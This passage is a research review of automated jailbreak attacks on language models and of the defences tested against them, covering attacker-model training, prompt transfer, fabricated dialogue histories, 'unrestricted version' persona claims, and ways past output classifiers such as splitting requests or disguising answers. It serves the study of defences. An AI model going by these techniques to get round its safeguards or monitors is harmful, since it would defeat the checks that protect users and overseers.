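The word "autonomous" also needs qualifying. The attackers didn't seem able to succeed when their instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. They needed detailed instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing, and they mostly used the kinds of persuasion suggested there. The study's claim that non-experts can now jailbreak models cheaply is true only of those who can get such instructions. The researchers have not published theirs, though one leaked copy would be enough for many people.

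### Small models trained to attack

The attackers so far were general-purpose models. Other researchers train a model, called an investigator, specifically to draw a certain behaviour out of a target. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained investigators from Qwen3.5 9B, a fairly small model, against Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The requests concerned dangerous materials, explosives and illegal drugs. They compared their own training method, Curriculum of Models, with an earlier one called the propensity bound and with direct training against the target.

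In one experiment, each investigator trained on a single request on which thousands of earlier attempts had failed. Curriculum of Models did best in all 12 combinations of request and target set-up, but its average success rate per prompt ranged from under 1 per cent to 61 per cent, and some runs found no successful prompt. The other two methods failed in almost all of the combinations.

In another experiment, each investigator trained on eight requests and then wrote prompts for 39 others. The figures are average success rates for a single prompt on those 39.

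| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum of Models | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |

The propensity bound went from failing almost completely to ranking first. Burzyński and colleagues noticed that its investigators trained on a single request often still refused to write prompts at the end of training, while those trained on several requests had stopped refusing. Refusals were only part of the problem, though. In a test on one request against gpt-oss-120b, the team removed the refusals before training, and still only one run in three had any success.

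The fabricated example exchanges that Dai and Patel gave GPT-OSS-20B had little effect on it, but more than half of the investigators' prompts succeeded against the larger model in the same OpenAI family. Although the two experiments used different models and requests, it would be unwise to assume that resistance to one technique carries over to another.

### Do stronger models make stronger attackers?

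*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) proposes that the success of an attack depends mainly on the gap in capability between attacker and target, as measured by benchmark scores. The paper fits a line for each target separately. Its median line is:

log(odds of success) = 1.73 × (capability gap) − 0.79

The formula gives a success rate of 31 per cent when there is no gap between attacker and target, 72 per cent when the attacker is one unit ahead on the paper's scale, and 7 per cent when it is one unit behind.

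On this account, the success rate rises with the attacker's capability and falls with the target's, so it stays the same if both improve equally. The models most at risk are older ones that remain in use after better attackers appear. Hagendorff and colleagues similarly worry that successive generations of models may become better at undermining the safety training of earlier ones, which they call "alignment regression."

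The capability gap can't be the whole explanation. The same Gemini attacker succeeded on 93 per cent of requests against GPT-4o and on 24 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to attribute to a difference in general ability. Kritz and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's way of training its models may be responsible. The scaling study allows for such differences by fitting a separate line to each model family, but a forecast from the median line leaves them out.

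Training the attacker can also make up for a lack of general ability. The 9-billion-parameter investigators often defeated a 120-billion-parameter target, and *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports successes by investigators with only 1 billion parameters. Benchmark scores probably predict attack success better for ordinary models than for models trained to attack.

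*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* also uses its line to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective once models surpass human ability. The forecast assigns the human attacker a fixed score of 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This is a strong assumption, because skill at finding jailbreaks may have little to do with an exam score, and people can use models to help them. The AI Security Institute quickly succeeded against GPT-5.5, which shows that expert testing was still effective in April 2026, whatever tools the testers used.

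### Prompts that work on more than one target

If jailbreak prompts transfer well between models, an attacker could search for one on a cheap or private model and then use it on a commercial one. The PAIR and TAP papers both describe experiments in which prompts that had worked on one target were tried on others, though the exact model versions differ between the two studies.

| Found on | Tried on | PAIR prompts that worked | TAP prompts that worked |
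|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Vicuna | 71% | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 65% | 25 of 45 (56%) |
| GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | 44% | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 52% | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Vicuna | Gemini Pro | 25% | 27 of 49 (55%) |
| Vicuna | GPT-4 | 27% | 7 of 49 (14%) |

Prompts found on GPT-4 worked on Vicuna far more often than the reverse, because a prompt that gets past a resistant model is more likely to get past a weaker one. This limits what an attacker gains from practising on an easy target. Hardly any prompts from either method worked on Llama 2, and only 5 of the 45 that TAP found on GPT-4 worked on Claude 3 Opus.

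Chao and colleagues think PAIR's prompts transfer because the prompts have an ordinary meaning and models trained on similar data have similar weaknesses. The strings GCG found on Vicuna support this, since they worked on GPT-4 only 4 per cent of the time, but they did slightly better than PAIR's prompts on GPT-3.5. All these rates cover only requests that an attack had already got one model to answer, so they would be lower for a full set of requests.

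### The same tools in developers' hands

Like an attacker, a developer who wants to find a model's weaknesses before releasing it needs a large supply of prompts that work. Burzyński and colleagues report that leading developers already use automated methods to find and fix vulnerabilities before release. The PAIR and TAP papers both suggest adding the prompts that their methods find to a model's safety training.

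Developers have several advantages over outside attackers. They can run as many queries as they can pay for, and they can test a model before anyone else has access to it. They can also write the attacks with a helpful-only model, as Anil and colleagues did, which avoids refusals. An outsider who relies on a commercial model has to get past its refusals, but one who can run an open-weight model may not. Training models to refuse to write jailbreaks will therefore slow down some attackers, but it won't stop those who have the skill and computing power to prepare their own model.

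## Tests of defences

A developer can respond to these techniques by changing the model's training, adding text to the prompt, restricting what callers can send or putting filters around the model. Any of these may also make the model less useful, since people have legitimate reasons to ask it to learn from examples or play a character.

### Training on many-shot attacks

Anil and colleagues tracked the many-shot curve while they trained Claude models, to find out whether more of the usual training would eventually stop the attack. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt contained few demonstrations. Neither reduced the exponent, so doubling the number of demonstrations still lowered the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer by the same proportion.

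They then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they paired many-shot prompts of up to 10 demonstrations with harmless answers, then tested the resulting model with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, a smaller Claude 2.0 model answered similar prompts and lost reward when its answers were harmful. Both methods raised the intercept, but neither changed the exponent or noticeably moved the floor K.

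How much a higher intercept is worth depends on the exponent. If K is zero in the power law, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given negative log-likelihood is:

n = (C ÷ target)^(1/α)

Doubling C therefore multiplies n by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5 and 16 if α is 0.25. The table shows the results for the invented case with a target of 12.5, on the assumption that each demonstration is 340 tokens long, roughly the length in the Claude 2.0 experiment.

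| Exponent α | Demonstrations if C = 100 | Demonstrations if C = 200 | Length of the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 | about 87,000 tokens |
| 0.25 | 4,096 | 65,536 | about 22 million tokens |

At the lower exponent, doubling C makes the prompt too long for even a 10-million-token context window, but at the higher exponent it still fits easily into many models' windows. Larger Claude models tended to have higher exponents, so the same rise in the intercept may protect a large model less than a small one.

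Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but they worry that an attacker can lower it again by adding a second kind of jailbreak. When they combined the demonstrations with a prompt based on competing objectives, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tried. A second jailbreak that halves C cancels training that doubled C. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that developers test combinations of attacks as well as single ones, because combinations are often more effective.

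### A result that contradicts this

Ackerman and Panickssery report that fine-tuning can flatten the curve after all. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate answer. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's general abilities.

Half of the attacks in the training data used the model's real role tags. The other half used made-up labels, because the researchers also wanted to test input cleaning, where a provider strips the real tags out of user input. An attacker would then have to mark the speakers in some other way.

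The table shows how often two judge models rated the answers appropriate after the longest attacks, most of which had 48 demonstrations. Where the judges' figures differ, it gives both.

| Attack | Original model, real tags | Original model, made-up tags | Fine-tuned model, real tags | Fine-tuned model, made-up tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 (also used in training) | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
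| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults (also used in training) | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the jailbreaks at this length. The curves for the insults and for the second and third question sets flattened or rose slightly, so extra demonstrations no longer helped the attacker. The curve for the first set still fell, though less steeply. By extending that curve, the researchers estimate that the attack would start to work again at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, four times as many as this model can take in.

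The training changed the exponent, at least for one small model and up to 48 demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues failed because their training data included made-up tags, without which the model didn't generalise beyond its training set.

The length of the training prompts could also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so most of the lengths they tested were longer than any in training. The training attacks in the Llama experiment had 8 to 65 demonstrations, which covered nearly all the lengths tested. A model may learn to resist attacks of the lengths it has seen and still be vulnerable to much longer ones. Someone could check this by repeating the training on a model with a long context window and testing it with several hundred demonstrations.

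Fine-tuning made the model more resistant with little loss of ability. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 7.73, which was not significantly different from the original's 7.85. However, when the judges compared answers to ordinary messages late in long conversations, they preferred the original model's answers 52 to 59 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18 to 23 per cent. The researchers attribute this to a change in style and expect more varied training data to fix it.

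### Adding warnings and examples to the prompt

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and add text to each prompt. Anil and colleagues tried two versions of this against a 205-shot attack with questions about deception. Putting examples of refusals at the start reduced the success rate only from 61 to 54 per cent. Warning the model about jailbreaks in plain language, both before and after the attack, reduced it to 2 per cent. Anil and colleagues didn't measure whether the warnings also made the model refuse harmless requests, which a provider would also need to know.

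The warnings may have worked better than the examples partly because of their position in the prompt. The example refusals all came before 205 harmful exchanges, while one of the warnings came right after them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one example of a refusal did almost nothing at the start of the prompt but nearly stopped the attack when it came after the final request.

They called this closing example SafeEnd and tested the same fixed text on four models. The figures below are success rates on HarmBench requests after 32 harmful demonstrations.

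| Model | No defence | Ten refusals in the prompt | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |

SafeEnd also did better than two methods that retrained the models, under which attacks on Llama still succeeded 25 and 28 per cent of the time. It remained effective as the attack grew to 256 demonstrations. It added about 0.05 seconds to each answer and hardly changed the scores on ordinary benchmarks. With SafeEnd, Llama wrongly refused 9.2 per cent of one set of harmless questions, up from 9.0. The largest increase in wrong refusals was Qwen's on another set, from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent.

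The results are impressive for one added example, but some details call for caution. The paper's main table lists Llama's undefended rate of 63.5 per cent under 32 demonstrations, while the text describes the same figure as a peak reached at 64. SafeEnd also cut two other attacks, which work through a gradual conversation, to exactly zero in all 16 combinations of attack, model and benchmark, including one where the attack had succeeded every time without the defence. The model may sometimes be responding to the closing example instead of the attacker's request just before it. The nearly unchanged benchmark scores count against this explanation, because the models still answered ordinary questions in the same position.

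The main tests also didn't include an attacker who knows about the closing example. A fixed text that a provider adds to every prompt is likely to leak, and attackers could then search for prompts that work despite it, as PAIR does for any other obstacle.

### When examples make a defence worse

Many developers already put safety instructions in the system prompt. Wang and colleagues tested a role prompt, which describes a safe assistant, and a task prompt, which asks for safe answers. They tested each with and without three example exchanges. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to AdvBench requests under six jailbreaks. In the examples used for these results, the assistant refuses. The averages in the last row are calculated from the figures above them.

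| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role prompt and refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded 7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.5 |
| Average | 75.5 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 82.4 |

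Most of the protection comes from the system prompt alone. Wang and colleagues recommend combining a role prompt with examples because they found an average gain of about 2 points. That average excludes the reasoning model, but their average loss for task prompts includes it. When both averages include all five models, adding the example refusals lowers the safe rate by 0.9 points with the role prompt and by 8.7 points with the task prompt. Across all four of their datasets, the losses average 0.9 and 4.0 points, respectively.

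A developer who adds examples to a safety instruction should therefore test the result, especially with a reasoning model. The finding that role prompts work better with examples than task prompts do is tentative, because the researchers used only one wording of each. They also tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that a safety instruction in the system prompt worked about as well as other defences in short contexts. The instruction became less effective as the researchers padded the context, until the model did worse than with no instruction at all. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, which depends on long prompts.

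The defences that held up in those tests acted on the model's internal activity at every token, so they were never far from the final request. Versions trained on an unrelated control text made the model easier to jailbreak at every length, so the content of the intervention mattered too. Ackerman and Panickssery had given up on a similar approach because their interventions were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they also disturbed normal processing. They were mostly trying to make the model notice who had written each passage, which may be harder than strengthening its tendency to refuse. Application developers can add a warning themselves, but they can use this kind of defence only if they run the model.

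### Invented history sent by the caller

A service that accepts conversation history from its callers without verifying it is vulnerable to fabricated dialogues, because the invented turns get the same tags as real ones. The provider can block this attack before the model reads anything.

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) of Microsoft showed that an attacker may need only a very short invented history. They tried one on models from several developers, with 11 forbidden tasks that ranged from a rant full of swearing to a recipe for ricin. They made five attempts at each task and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. The attack succeeded on all 11 tasks with both sizes of Llama 3.1 they tested, and on 6 with OpenAI's o1. Llama 2 was the only model on which it failed every time.

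This seems to conflict with the many-shot experiments, in which a few demonstrations hardly ever worked on Claude 2.0. The difference may be that those demonstrations were about other requests, while the short history was about what the attacker wanted. The method of counting also makes the results look stronger, since an attack with a 20 per cent success rate has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

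Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies but tested neither. In the first, the provider stores the conversation on its servers and accepts only the user's next message. Users then cannot invent earlier answers, but storing every conversation is expensive.

The second is a cryptographic signature. When the model answers, the provider's software uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text of the conversation, and sends it with the answer. The caller returns the conversation and the code with the next request. The software recomputes the code, and if anyone has changed a word, the two codes won't match. The provider needs to store only the key. The signature has to cover the order of the turns as well as their text, or a caller could combine genuine answers from several conversations into a false one.

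Either remedy would hinder developers who write assistant turns for good reasons, such as showing the model what format to use. A provider could still accept unsigned turns but mark them as examples from the caller. The defence would then rely on training the model to treat the mark correctly, rather than on a reliable check.

These remedies also work only for models accessed through an interface, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls everything that goes into it. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into such models, but a person with the weights could presumably train the check away, as people already do with refusals.

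### Text pasted into one message

A signature does not protect against a transcript that the attacker pastes into a single message. The provider's records would correctly show that the user wrote the whole message, and the model would still have to treat the supposed assistant's answers as quoted text.

Removing the real role tags from user text helps somewhat, because a pasted transcript then can't contain markers identical to those in a real conversation. In the table of results for Llama 3.1 8B, this stopped nearly all the harmful answers, though not the insults. But Anil and colleagues found that changing the tags either had no effect on the attack on Claude 2.0 or made it slightly stronger.

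Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model failed to understand the made-up tags. A more capable model would work out which speaker each tag stood for, as Claude did when "banana" and "orange" stood for the two speakers. If they are right, cleaning the input will protect new models less than these results suggest, and fine-tuning will matter more. Removing every ordinary word that could label a speaker isn't practical, because people often ask models to summarise interviews or edit plays.

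An attacker can also build a real conversation in which the model's own answers gradually become more harmful. Each answer would have a valid signature.

### Ranking instructions by their source

A superior-model persona usually works without invented turns or special tags, so the interface measures don't apply to it. The most direct defence is to train the model to give its standing instructions more authority than a user's claims about its identity. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends preventing user instructions from redefining the model's role or switching off its safety behaviour.

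OpenAI calls its ranking of sources the instruction hierarchy. The system message, which comes from OpenAI, ranks highest. Below it are the message from the developer of an application, then the user's message, and finally text from tools such as a search engine. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it by the set of answers that remain acceptable after each source has had its say, starting from the top:

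new set = old set ∩ answers the next source would accept, if any answers are left; otherwise, new set = old set

A system message might rule out instructions for making weapons. If a user then asks for an answer in the voice of a pirate, the model should give one that follows both instructions. If a user says that the model is now an unrestricted version and must explain how to make a bomb, no answer can follow both, so the model should ignore the user's demand. The model can't check whether it has really been upgraded, but it doesn't need to, because a user has no authority to announce an upgrade.

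It is hard to get a model to follow the ranking when someone is trying to break it. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning on tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word. They left out jailbreaks, since judging those requires another model, whose mistakes the trained model might learn to exploit. An attacker model without safety training wrote the conflicting messages. It could test each draft on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revise it based on the result, much as in PAIR. The attacks became harder to resist as GPT-5 Mini improved. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and GPT-5 Mini lost reward for refusing them.

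These are some of the results, all of which OpenAI reports about its own model.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to human red-teamers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| System message obeyed over the user's | 84% | 95% |
| Developer's message obeyed over the user's | 83% | 95% |
| System message obeyed over the developer's | 86% | 86% |
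| Answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The improvement carried over to attacks outside the training. One of these inserts a false system message that gives the attacker authority, much as many persona prompts do. Human red-teamers still succeeded about one time in eight. The last row and a similar fall in a user preference score suggest that the model became slightly less pleasant to use, but its results in science and mathematics hardly changed.

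In one row of the table, the model was no better than before at obeying the system message over the developer's message. Anyone who calls a model from their own software can write the developer's message, so an attacker with that access doesn't have to pose as a user, and only the system message ranks above what they write.

The ranking also lists only the system, developer, user and tools, and omits earlier assistant turns. It therefore doesn't specify what a model should do when a fabricated dialogue shows it breaking the rules. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that an earlier test set, IHEval, includes conversation history among its sources of conflict, so researchers could test how models respond.

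### Classifiers around the model

A separate classifier can block an answer even after a persona or a hundred demonstrations have jailbroken the main model, because it only has to detect the harmful content, not the technique. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used one model to check the user's input and another to check the answer as the main model wrote it. This version led to refusals in an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations (19 in the sample of 5,000) and required 23.7 per cent more computing.

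Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found ways past this system. Some attackers broke a request into harmless-looking pieces, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 and 32.3 per cent, a jailbreak tax of 34 and 56 per cent.

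The team replaced the separate input check with a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. People then tried to find universal jailbreaks for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give.

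| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

The new classifier seems to have halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two-stage result is less likely to be due to chance, but that test used different questions and rewards.

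To save money, the two-stage system uses a small classifier to check everything and pass about a tenth of it to a larger one, which makes the final decision. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. In the version meant for real use, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the main model produces anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

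Anthropic reports that this final version flags 0.05 per cent of real traffic and needs a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. If the first system's overhead of 23.7 per cent is still a fair guide, the new overhead is around 1 per cent. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The same was true of the two-stage system in its official test. Experts working outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the result for the final version may not last either.

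All these figures come from the developer. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is independent evidence that some current systems are hard to break, but it doesn't show whether this is due to the classifiers or the models' training.

The classifiers in these tests also covered only weapons capable of mass casualties, so they would not block a persona that gets a model to write racist abuse. Extending the classifiers to every kind of forbidden request would probably cause more false alarms, because the line between harmful and harmless requests is less clear for insults or political lies than for nerve agents.

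### Repeated probing from one account

Filters that check one conversation at a time miss the most obvious sign of an automated attacker, the number of attempts. A typical PAIR success against GPT-4 took dozens of prompts, nearly all about the same forbidden request. A provider that looks at an account's whole history could notice such a series even if it couldn't predict which prompt would work.

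Judging by Anthropic's figures, this could be effective. If a classifier flags 0.05 per cent of ordinary exchanges at random, someone who has 20 exchanges in a day will get three or more flags about once in 7 million days. An account with three flags in an afternoon is therefore very unlikely to belong to an ordinary user flagged by chance. But real false alarms aren't random. A toxicologist might set off the classifier every working day, so a provider would need a way to review accounts before closing them.

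Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts. They can also develop a prompt on an open-weight model, where no provider is watching, and send only the finished version to the target. The second method leaves very little to detect, but it is less reliable because many prompts don't transfer between models.
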